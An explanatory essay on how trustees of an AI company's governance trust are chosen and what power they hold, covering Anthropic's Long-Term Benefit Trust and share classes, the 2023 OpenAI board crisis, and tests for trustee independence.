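# Choosing the trustees of an AI company's governance trust

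## What a governance trust is and what its trustees can do

A governance trust is a body outside a company's management and investors that has legal power over who sits on the company's board. Its members, the trustees, choose directors, who oversee the people running the company. The trust's purpose is to hold the company to its stated mission when investors might prefer something else.

The best-known example is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. The Trust has room for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, and it elects a majority of the company's board. Similar but older arrangements include the nonprofit board that oversees the business of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the independent board that the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's has had to guard its social mission under a corporate owner.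 In each case someone has to choose the members, and outsiders have to judge from those choices whether the oversight is real. That judgment depends on the members' powers. Anthropic's trustees have more power in some ways, and less in others, than the word "control" suggests.

### How a corporation is controlled

In an ordinary corporation, stockholders elect the directors, the directors appoint the chief executive and oversee the leadership, and the executives hire and manage everyone else. When Anthropic first explained the Trust to the public, it listed the ways this structure encourages directors to put financial returns first. Stockholders can remove directors as well as elect them, and only stockholders can sue directors for failing in their duties. Companies also often pay directors in stock, so directors gain when the share price rises. A director who wanted to put the public first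 would therefore answer to people with a financial reason to object.

Anthropic's complaint about this default concerns its effect on the general public. Customers, workers and suppliers deal with a company directly, so they can hold out for terms that account for any harm to them. The public has no such chance to bargain over externalities, which are effects on people who never agreed to them, such as a factory's pollution or the danger a failing bank poses to the financial system. Anthropic expects AI to produce unusually large externalities, from national security risks to threats to humanity as a whole, and it expects the ordinary chain of control to serve the public worse the larger they are. Someone who expects AI's externalities to be of ordinary size therefore has much less reason to want a trust.

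A first remedy is the public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. These directors can clearly sacrifice returns for the sake of outsiders, while lawyers disagree about how far the directors of an ordinary corporation may do so. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. The purpose in its certificate of incorporation is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

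But under this form, stockholders still elect and remove the directors, and only stockholders can sue to enforce the directors' duties. A board that gave the mission no weight would breach its duty, but the stockholders who could sue might well be the people who profited from the breach. Anthropic acknowledged that the form lets directors legally consider the public interest but doesn't make them answerable to the public or give them any incentive to consider it.

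### What the Trust adds

The Trust changes who elects the company's directors. The article *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the Trust as the company's main innovation on top of the public benefit form and says it is based on a special class of shares.

Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust under Delaware common law. Most trusts hold property for named people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust serves a purpose instead, and this one's purpose is the same as Anthropic's own. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company responsibly balances its stockholders' returns against its public purpose and the interests of those its conduct affects. The trust agreement authorizes the company to enforce these terms, along with groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for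 long enough. Because the trust's job is to restrain the company and its stockholders, they have strong reason to act against trustees who do too much but little reason to act against trustees who do nothing.

The special shares are called Class T stock. Anthropic wrote them into its charter when it closed its Series C, a round of venture funding, and only the Trust holds them. They give the Trust the right to elect and remove a fixed number of directors, but they pay nothing and carry no vote on matters put to stockholders in general.

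That number grew in steps. A forerunner, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in Anthropic's investment documents in 2021 but was not due to elect its first director until 2023. The design that replaced it tied each new seat to dates and funding milestones, with a majority of the board promised within four years. Anthropic said it went slowly because it wanted time to correct an experimental structure, and because it supposed that a young company works best with few people to satisfy, while a mature one has larger effects on society and needs more checks. Investors got a board seat of their own at the same time. By 2024 the Trust could elect one of five directors, with a second seat due that July and a third in November. Class T now elects four of seven.

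Trustees have two lesser tools, advance notice and advice. The Class T terms include what Anthropic calls protective provisions, which require the company to notify the Trust before certain actions that could significantly alter the corporation or its business. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a commentary on the charter as it stood before the company went public, reports that Anthropic had to give the Trust five calendar days to intervene before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half of the total voting power. The commentary favors a 2% threshold but admits not knowing what drawbacks that would have. The notice requirement doesn't let trustees veto an action. In practice, they can use the five days only to replace directors, and only if they already know whom they would appoint. Anthropic also describes the Trust as advising the board and the leadership on how to increase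 the benefits of advanced AI and reduce its risks, but neither has to follow that advice.

The trustees cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. NDTV Profit found no such power in the prospectus; the Trust exercises its authority through the make-up of the board. To remove Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a board member, the trustees would need enough Class T directors willing to vote him out, and might have to replace unwilling ones to get them. Four of the seven votes would normally be enough, so the trustees could do this, but the process would be slow and visible in advance.

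Trustees do not manage the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's registration statement expressly denies them authority over daily management and strategy, so they do not approve what Claude may say. The directors the Trust elects are not its delegates. All directors owe the same legal duties, whoever chose them, and the trustees' influence over a Class T director comes only from having chosen that person and being able to choose another. Anthropic intended the Trust for rare decisions with very large consequences, not for routine business. Its example was that the Trust could make sure the leadership has reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against hostile states, rather than to be first to market.

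### The founders' share

In October 2026 Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. The documents it had to file are the fullest official account of how the Trust's power fits with everyone else's. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure that American law requires before such a sale, sets out five classes of common stock. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November under the ticker ANT, after an offering at $83 a share that raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

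| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One vote a share on general matters, at most 49.9% of the total while Class F exists | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | None |
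| T | The Trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The newest class of stock, Class F, consists of a single share, which the co-founders hold through a limited liability company, the Founder LLC. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking its shareholders to approve the class before the offering. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything stockholders decide, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not pick, and issuing more stock does not reduce that percentage. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that each continuing founder has one vote inside the LLC. If no majority agrees, the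 share's votes divide in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. The share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. A founder's vote does not depend on wealth, which matters because each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

The two special shares count in different votes, so, as Popular AI rightly warns, they should not be added together or compared in size. The Trust fills four of the board's seven seats and has no vote on the other three. The founders normally decide those three, along with mergers and other resolutions that go to stockholders generally, but have no vote in the Trust's elections. Anthropic told public investors in the filing that they will generally not affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

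Because a single holder, the Trust, elects most of Anthropic's directors, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from some of the usual requirements, including an independent committee for nominations and corporate governance. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), carrying a Reuters report, notes that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The Trust was meant to place outsiders over management, and its designers may not have had in mind that it would also let a senior manager fill a committee seat otherwise reserved for an independent director.

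### The stockholder override

The most serious limit on the trustees is the stockholder override, which lets stockholders take their powers away. Under "failsafe" provisions that Anthropic disclosed when it set up the Trust, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company said it included these provisions because few people get an experimental design right the first time. It also said that the required supermajorities would rise as the Trust gained seats, so that the arrangement would become harder to undo as the stakes grew.

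How much this threatens the Trust depends on the size of the supermajority and on who can assemble one. Percentages that commentators quoted before October 2026 are a poor guide to either, because the charter then had neither the founders' share nor the employees' Class E. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as Class F lasts, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust.

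By rough arithmetic, the founders might need the employees' votes for an override, and outside investors would need the founders'. The seven founders also own about 1.7 billion ordinary Class A shares, the sum of the holdings (some of them options) that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reproduces from the amended prospectus. The Tech Portal values the company at about $1.1 trillion on shares outstanding at the offer price, which implies some 13 billion shares, so the founders own roughly an eighth. Added to Class F, that gives them about 56% of a general stockholder vote, or slightly more, since the total includes Class N shares, which do not vote. All other stockholders together have about 44%. If the override counted votes the same way, the founders could win a simple majority alone but not a two-thirds vote, and outside investors could win neither without them. The override may well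 have its own rules, with Class E presumably giving employees their part in it. Even then, nobody is likely to dismantle the Trust against the founders' wishes while Class F exists.

This makes the Trust much safer from impatient investors but weaker against management. A fund that bought up Class A shares to strip the trustees of their seats and install a board more interested in profit would run into the 49.9% ceiling, and Amazon and Google, whose stakes are each worth more than $100 billion, hold non-voting Class N stock. But if the trustees came to believe that the chief executive was taking unacceptable risks and began replacing directors to remove him, the people best placed to stop them would be the chief executive himself, his six co-founders, and the staff who work for him. He has only one of the seven votes in the Founder LLC, and his co-founders might side with the trustees, but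 at least four of the six would have to do so.

Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left, because Class F lapses and Class T has no expiry date. The remaining directors would then depend on the Class A holders, and much of any supermajority against the Trust probably would too. This would return influence to the investors whom Class F had shut out. The Standard describes two ways Anthropic has prepared for that period. The board will divide into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, an old defense against hostile takeovers because a buyer cannot replace every director at once. And if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the Class T stock, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the public benefit purpose. This second safeguard relies only on the legal duty, which Anthropic had thought insufficient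 when it created the Trust.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, likewise controls OpenAI's public benefit corporation by appointing the company's directors. Some months before Anthropic's public filing, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper comparing the two companies. The magazine said the key difference was that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement at Anthropic, a provision it called a kill switch.

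### The charge that the Trust is powerless

The best-known criticism of the Trust, a 2024 post called *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, centered on the override and argued mostly that evidence was missing. Anthropic cited the Trust as a reason to believe the company would put safety ahead of profit, but it had not published the Trust's terms. The information it had released suggested that stockholders could overrule, modify or abolish the Trust. Nothing public showed that the trustees could do anything the stockholders disliked. Outsiders therefore had no grounds for giving the company credit for the structure, whatever its merits.

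The word "maybe" matters here, and an obvious reply is that the trustees have power even if stockholders can revoke it. Until stockholders do so, the trustees elect directors, and those directors vote. Revoking the power would also require a supermajority to abolish a safeguard that the company has advertised for years, and the trustees could resign in protest. Anthropic could then lose staff, customers and the goodwill of governments. The reply works well for small and medium disagreements, where stockholders would lose more by overriding the trustees than by giving way. It works less well for the extreme cases that justified the Trust in the first place, because stockholders would then have the most to lose by leaving the trustees alone.

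Later disclosures answered several of the questions raised in the post. The timetable for the Trust's seats came out within months, and in an update the post's author stopped worrying about the unpublished milestones, but not about the investors' power. When the charter became available, commentary on it reported, with some surprise, that the Class T stock lasts until the Trust itself chooses to convert it, and that Anthropic cannot disempower the holder in the meantime. The failsafe remains, however, and by Anthropic's own account stockholders can use it in large enough numbers. The charter did not show how much stock each party held, and hence who might together hold enough to do so. The registration statement supplied much of that information, and it shifted the concern from the investors to the founders, because the votes lay mainly with them.

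The demand for a demonstration that the trustees would use their power has not been met, and no filing could meet it. A charter can establish that the trustees are able to remove a director, but whether they would do so over the objections of the founders, staff and investors depends on who the trustees are.

The documents leave much to the trustees' judgment. The trustees must ensure that Anthropic "responsibly" balances its aims, and they decide what counts as responsible. They have a right to notice of certain large corporate changes, but the decision to release a dangerous model need not be among them, so the trustees may have to find out by asking. They would then have to understand the technical evidence well enough to disagree with the people who produced it, choose better directors, and act before the decision became irreversible, knowing that the founders and employees might undo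 what they had done. With the same share of Class T stock, one group of five trustees might replace half the board, while another that lacked the knowledge, time or willingness to confront the company could leave all of these powers unused without breaking any rule that somebody else has a strong reason to enforce.

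## What the OpenAI board's membership shows

In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. This is the clearest case of directors responsible for protecting a company's mission using their power against its chief executive. Five days later Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him had agreed to leave.

OpenAI had no separate trustees at the time. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors and controlled the subsidiary that ran the business, in which Microsoft and other investors held stakes. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, conclude that these directors apparently had no obligation except to carry out the mission. Every investor had received a notice advising them to think of the money "in the spirit of a donation". No stockholder vote could override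 the board, which, unlike Anthropic's trustees, could dismiss the chief executive directly. The directors had nearly complete legal power, so something else must explain their defeat, and much of the argument since then has been about who they were.

### From nine directors to six

The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left in the following months, according to Newsday: Reid Hoffman, an investor and co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's brain-implant company, Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman who briefly ran for president. Hoffman said he was leaving to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, because he had co-founded Inflection AI, which makes its own chatbot. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Altman had insisted on his departure and that Hoffman was privately unhappy about it. Zilis also had an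 apparent conflict, because she had children with Musk, who founded a competing laboratory, xAI, that same year.

The remaining directors did not fill the seats. They had been quarrelling for more than a year, partly over who should replace departed members, according to *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, Willison's summary of New York Times reporting.

Three of the six remaining members worked for the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were outsiders. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora and had been an executive at Facebook. Tasha McCauley was a management scientist at the policy research institute RAND and had been chief executive of the technology company GeoSim Systems. Helen Toner directed strategy at a Georgetown University center that studies security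 and emerging technology. Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, infers that Holden Karnofsky picked Toner to succeed him on the board in 2021. The two knew each other through Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that Karnofsky helped found.

### Five days in November

Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He set them out for the outside directors in a 52-page memo. Much of his material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). On 16 November Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Murati interim chief executive.

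They told Altman by video call the next day and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Brockman lost his seat and quit in protest. Microsoft, which held 49% of the subsidiary, found out moments before the public. Microsoft, fellow investor Thrive Capital and OpenAI's senior managers began pressing for Altman's return.

Murati soon took Altman's side. On 19 November the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. By the following day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Murati's name came first on the letter. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he did so to save the company from destruction (Fortune, 2026). The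 board gave in on 22 November.

Two later sources provide evidence about what went wrong. The first is a review by the law firm WilmerHale for OpenAI, which published a summary in March 2024 but not the full findings. According to the summary, the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale also found that they had the discretion to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it. The second source is sworn testimony from 2026, when Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, took the company to trial over its turn toward profit. The jury rejected his suit on 18 May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

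Neither source is neutral. Most of the directors who received WilmerHale's findings got their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back, and the former directors who testified were defending their own decision. The verdict also does little to settle whether the board had judged Altman correctly, because Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose.

Four explanations of the defeat compete, and each would lead someone choosing trustees to look for different people.

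### Experience and standing

The most common explanation is that the directors were amateurs. On this view, removing a powerful chief executive takes skills that people learn by running or overseeing large organizations, and these directors had too few of those skills and too little reputation for employees and investors to trust them anyway. Lifeboat Foundation's *These Are The People That Fired OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* reports one venture capitalist's complaint that the board had little traditional governance after Hoffman left.

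Some of the trial testimony supports this. Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city" and said he never got a clear account of how Altman had lacked candor, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Sutskever defended his part but described the decision as rushed and the board as inexperienced and badly advised. WilmerHale similarly criticized the directors for hurrying, giving major stakeholders no warning, making no full inquiry and not letting Altman answer their concerns.

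They also appointed a successor without being sure of her support. Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, while the board was counting on Murati to do that. Murati testified that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she had pressed the board for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

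But the directors did not divide by experience in the way this explanation requires. D'Angelo was running a well-known company and McCauley had run a smaller one, and both voted for the dismissal. Hoffman had more standing than anyone who remained, and Semafor suggests that he might have used it to stop the dismissal, not that he would have carried it out better. Trustees recruited for their stature in business may therefore be better able to remove a chief executive but less inclined to do so.

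The directors also had some reason for haste and secrecy. Altman had rebuked Toner that autumn over a research paper she co-wrote, which criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023) reported that he then misled directors about one another's views, suggesting that others agreed she should resign. Directors who believed this could reasonably fear that a full inquiry, with everyone notified, would give him time to divide them.

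The directors gave few reasons for dismissing Altman even after the news was out, when secrecy could no longer protect them, so fear of him does not explain why they said so little. Someone who had been through a contested dismissal would probably have prepared a public explanation and a committed successor beforehand. The evidence is a good reason to include at least one such person among the trustees, but a weaker reason to fill every seat with executives.

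### What the directors knew

The former directors gave the court a different explanation, that their judgment was sound but management withheld information from them. If that is right, other directors would have done no better, and OpenAI should have changed what the board was told.

Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. This did not surprise her, because she was "used to the board not being very informed" (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* reports that she and McCauley also said Altman had told them a new model had cleared a safety review when it hadn't. Field's list of alleged omissions includes Altman's ownership stake in OpenAI's startup fund. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports McCauley's view that Altman was not forthcoming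 enough for a structure as unusual as OpenAI's to work.

Witnesses with other loyalties said similar things. Zilis, who was close to Musk, recalled that the board was extremely concerned that the company had released ChatGPT without adequately informing it. Murati, who had campaigned for Altman's return, said that he told different people opposite things and did not always tell the truth. *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer put the former directors' accusations to Altman, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of it. The claim that the directors were poorly informed is thus fairly well supported, but the claim that Altman intended this depends more on their word.

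This testimony also helps reconcile WilmerHale's summary with the popular belief that the board dismissed Altman over safety. A false report about a safety review concerns both candor and safety. The directors could have concluded that they could not oversee a company whose chief executive misreported such things, even if they did not think any particular product was dangerous.

The timing, however, counts against lack of information as an explanation of the defeat. The directors knew enough by 16 November to reach a decision. They lost in the days afterwards, when they had the memo and their critics were the ones asking for facts. They could also have done more to inform themselves. In the year between ChatGPT's release and the dismissal, the directors had full control of the company and could have demanded regular reports or hired their own staff to examine its safety work, rather than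 getting used to being uninformed.

The board eventually got the information from two executives, Sutskever and Murati. Sutskever said in a deposition for the Musk case that he had relied heavily on Murati and had not checked some of her accounts with the people involved. Both then signed the letter against the board. A governance trust has the same weakness if its trustees hear about the company only from its managers, and Anthropic's trustees are one step further from the company than OpenAI's directors were.

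### Employees, investors and the threat to leave

Perhaps no choice of directors would have made a difference. An AI company depends on researchers who can leave and on expensive computing that only a few investors can supply. OpenAI's employees held equity, and Thrive had been preparing to buy some of it at a valuation of about $86 billion. Microsoft had the money and computers to take in the whole staff. On this account, the directors' legal control gave them little power once everyone whose cooperation they needed had sided with Altman.

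The directors seem to have had the nerve to hold out. When Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told them that it could not be their duty to let the company die, one of them replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. During the crisis Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". They eventually gave in, but holding out would not obviously have served the mission, since the same people would have continued the same work at Microsoft, where nobody was charged with protecting the mission. Toner and McCauley drew a similar conclusion in The Economist in May 2024, arguing that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves under the pressure of profit.

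The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the board could not have changed the employees' minds. In their letter, the employees complained about "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman" and about the replacement of Murati, both of which a more careful board could have handled differently. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she had signed because she expected her colleagues to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and she thought Microsoft would care even less about safety. She signed more to prevent the company's collapse than to support Altman. Nobody knows how many others signed for such reasons, but the fact that nine in ten employees signed is poor evidence that as many would have left whatever the board had said.

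Murati's conduct matters most here. She had supplied much of the case against Altman but, according to Toner, showed no interest in telling her team so. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". If Murati had explained on the first day why she had gone to the board, the letter might have had fewer signatures, or someone else's name at the top. That is a guess, and it comes from a director with reason to blame somebody else.

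The directors' defeat was not total. Altman returned as chief executive but did not regain his board seat until the following March, and D'Angelo stayed on the board. One case cannot show that trustees will always lose to employees and investors, but it does show that they need some staff support before confronting a chief executive and are unlikely to win that support in a weekend.

### Vacancies and insiders

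The last explanation is the three seats that had emptied earlier. Four votes were a majority of the six remaining directors, but a board of nine would have required five. Semafor reported that the smaller board put Altman at a disadvantage, although he had pushed Hoffman out himself. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had been waiting for a time when most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman, and that a series of departures had brought this about.

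An earlier episode supports the same conclusion. According to the Times reporting that Willison quotes, researchers who left to found Anthropic first went to OpenAI's board to try to push Altman out, and failed. The board had the same powers then but different members. The complaints and evidence may also have differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The employees on the board affected the outcome as much as the vacant seats did. If Sutskever had voted with Altman and Brockman, the board would have split three against three and Altman would have stayed. When Sutskever changed his mind four days later, the remaining three lost their only colleague with authority among the researchers. Murati told a Microsoft executive that the board was close to resigning because Sutskever had signed the letter. Employees who sit on an oversight board can bring it information that outsiders would never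 get, as Sutskever did. They also have careers, friends and stock at the company, which influence them most when the company is in danger.

This is the best-supported explanation of how the dismissal came about, but it explains much less about why the dismissal failed. It is also uncertain how the missing directors would have voted. Zilis testified that she had raised concerns about Altman internally, and Hurd's view is unknown. If a full board would have protected Altman, only people who think the four directors were wrong about him would consider that better oversight. Whichever way a full board voted, nobody could have attributed its decision to which directors happened to have left recently.

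### Who chose the replacement board

The two sides spent much of the crisis bargaining over seats. Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a "configuration" of directors, and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work. Nadella testified that the parties considered 14 possible new directors and that Microsoft's group vetoed at least two, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. The settlement kept D'Angelo on a three-person board with Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The three were to appoint a full board, as The Week's *Who is Helen Toner?* (2023) noted. Microsoft received the right to send an observer.

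The people OpenAI's board was supposed to oversee had a say in choosing its current members, though they did not do all of the choosing. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) oversimplifies when it says that Altman himself selected the board. D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, took part in choosing the first new directors, and the sitting directors formally appointed the later ones. But Altman and Microsoft were able to refuse candidates while the board's future was being settled, and everyone who joined later was invited by a board formed on terms Altman and Microsoft had accepted.

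In March 2024, the board announced the review's findings, returned Altman to his seat and added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, who later became an OpenAI executive. Other directors joined afterward. Fried and Reiter name eight directors of the nonprofit, which has been called the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025.

| Foundation director | Background | Also a director of the company |
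|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Software executive, formerly of Salesforce | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Physician, former head of the Gates Foundation | Yes |
| Zico Kolter | Professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University | No |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | Yes |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Yes |
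| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer and former Sony executive | Yes |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Yes |

The new directors are the people one would appoint after concluding that the old ones lacked experience and standing. Most have led large institutions, and none is obscure. Kolter is the only AI researcher, and none has a background like Toner's in AI policy research. Jesse Fried told Gioino that all the board members who cared about safety are gone. That fairly describes who left, but it doesn't mean that nobody on the present board cares about safety, since Kolter's research includes work on how to break the safeguards of AI models. Still, the new directors' record gives outsiders little idea of when they would overrule Altman.

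### The attorneys general's conditions

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. State attorneys general supervise charities, so the nonprofit is overseen by those of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it largely operates. After talks with both offices, OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control. The restructuring it completed on 28 October 2025 left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, with 26% of its equity. Microsoft held 27%, and other investors and employees held the rest.

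Fried and Reiter use letters from the two attorneys general to describe the conditions on which they agreed not to object. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and the attorneys general expect it to further the mission when it appoints or removes them. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides who meets that test. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the interests of stockholders.

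The Foundation must also keep its Safety and Security Committee, which can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Anthropic's trustees have no power this specific. The committee's chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board. Kolter holds that post. When Fried and Reiter checked in April 2026, every other Foundation director was also a director of the company.

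OpenAI says the overlap keeps the mission and commercial success moving together and avoids "fragmented governance". The former directors' testimony gives this some support. People who sit on the company's board see the information it receives, so they are less likely to learn about a product from social media. A separate Foundation board might know less and act later.

Because seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sit on the company's board, the Foundation's right to appoint and remove the company's directors loses most of its value as a check. If the company's board approved something that betrayed the mission, the Foundation's directors would have to judge a decision that seven of them had taken part in, and to remedy it they would have to remove themselves or each other. The attorneys general's rule about the committee chair guarantees that at least one Foundation director is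 not on the company's board. One director can raise an alarm and ask for documents but can't outvote the other seven.

### Whether the new guardians are more constrained

Fried told Gioino that the present guardians are "not really constrained any more" than the directors of 2023 were. He was talking mainly about constraints from investors, not about whether anyone checks the company's managers. In their paper, Fried and Reiter ask whether investors can stop guardians from damaging the company, and they think the restructuring barely changed investors' ability to do so.

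They argue that the new legal duties require the company's directors to disregard profit on safety and security issues, which arise in many AI projects, so this rule covers much of what the directors do. On other issues, directors have the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation to balance competing interests, but Delaware law does not tell them how much weight to give each one. An informed and disinterested decision stands unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it, and even then directors without a conflict of interest would not have to pay damages. Holders of two-thirds of the shares not owned by the Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months, but the Foundation can immediately choose their replacements.

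The argument is persuasive about investors, but less so if "constrained" includes answering to the state. The 2025 conditions give the attorneys general written commitments they can cite. Fried and Reiter accept that the attorneys general could apparently step in if the Foundation kept directors who acted against the mission, or if the safety committee neglected its work, but doubt that the two offices have the will, the means or the political strength to do so effectively. That doubt is a prediction, since neither office has yet been tested.

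Fried and Reiter nevertheless do not expect another confrontation like the one in 2023 soon. One reason is that OpenAI presumably chose the new directors in part because it expected them to behave differently from the old ones. The new directors also know that engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere, that rivals have caught up, and that the Foundation's 26% stake gives them more to distribute if the company prospers. For now, Fried and Reiter think the directors are more likely to let profit or growth prevail over the mission than to start a destructive confrontation. They expect that danger to grow again over decades, because the board's membership will change and the Foundation's directors choose their own successors.

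## Independence from the company, its money and its circle

Anthropic tried to keep its trustees free of financial stakes in the company. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* noted that OpenAI's staff had a stake of this kind in their own company when they took sides against its board. But a trustee who owns no shares may still work with the company, be close to its founders, run an organization funded by the founders' friends, or hope for a job at the company. Any one of these ties could make a trustee reluctant to act against management, so outsiders learn little from the word "independent" until they know which ties the trustee lacks.

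### Five tests

Each kind of independence needs a test that a real candidate could fail.

| Independence from | A trustee fails if |
|---|---|
| Profits | The trustee or a member of the household owns shares or options in the company, or the trustee's pay rises with its performance |
| Employment and business | The company has employed the trustee or paid them for advice in the past three years, or does substantial business with their organization |
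| The founders | The trustee is related to a founder, has shared a home with one, or is a close friend of one |
| Funders | The trustee's organization would have to cut staff or programs if the company, its founders or its large investors stopped giving |
| A future job | The trustee has discussed working for the company, or goes to work there within a set time of leaving |

Outsiders can use records to settle most questions about a trustee's shares, salary and contracts. But no register lists friendships, and outsiders usually learn of a job offer only after somebody has accepted it. A trustee could therefore pass every test outsiders can run and still be unwilling to dismiss a friend.

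The ban on shares needs an exception for funds that track the whole stock market. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so these funds will buy them, and almost any trustee with a pension will own a tiny part of the company. A sensible rule would still forbid any other stake in the company.

Delaware judges have drawn similar lines for directors. In 2003, one refused to accept two Stanford professors as independent investigators of insiders at the software company Oracle, because the insiders included another Stanford professor and actual or potential donors to the university. Both investigators had tenure, so no donor could have had them fired, but the judge thought that people respond to more than money. A year later, in a case about Martha Stewart's company, the state's supreme court held that friendship and a shared social circle were not enough on their own to cast doubt on a director's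 independence. A governance trust can be stricter than that, because whoever picks a trustee can choose someone else, whereas the court had to decide whether a lawsuit could go ahead.

### Nasdaq's definition and Anthropic's promises

Under Nasdaq's listing rules, a director is not independent if, in the past three years, the company has employed them, paid them more than $120,000 in any twelve months for anything except board service, or employed a close relative of theirs as an executive officer. An executive of another organization is also not independent if that organization has paid the company, or received from it, more than $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue in a year, whichever is larger. The company's board must also decide that no other relationship would interfere with the director's judgment.

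These rules cover employment and business ties well, but they don't limit friendships, donations from a company's founders, or jobs a director might take later. They also let independent directors own shares. The exchange wants directors to protect stockholders from managers, and owning shares gives them a reason to do that. Anthropic's trustees must be able to restrain stockholders too, and owning shares would give them a reason not to.

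The Nasdaq rules do not apply to the trustees, because they are not directors. Their independence depends on the trust agreement and on Anthropic keeping its promises.

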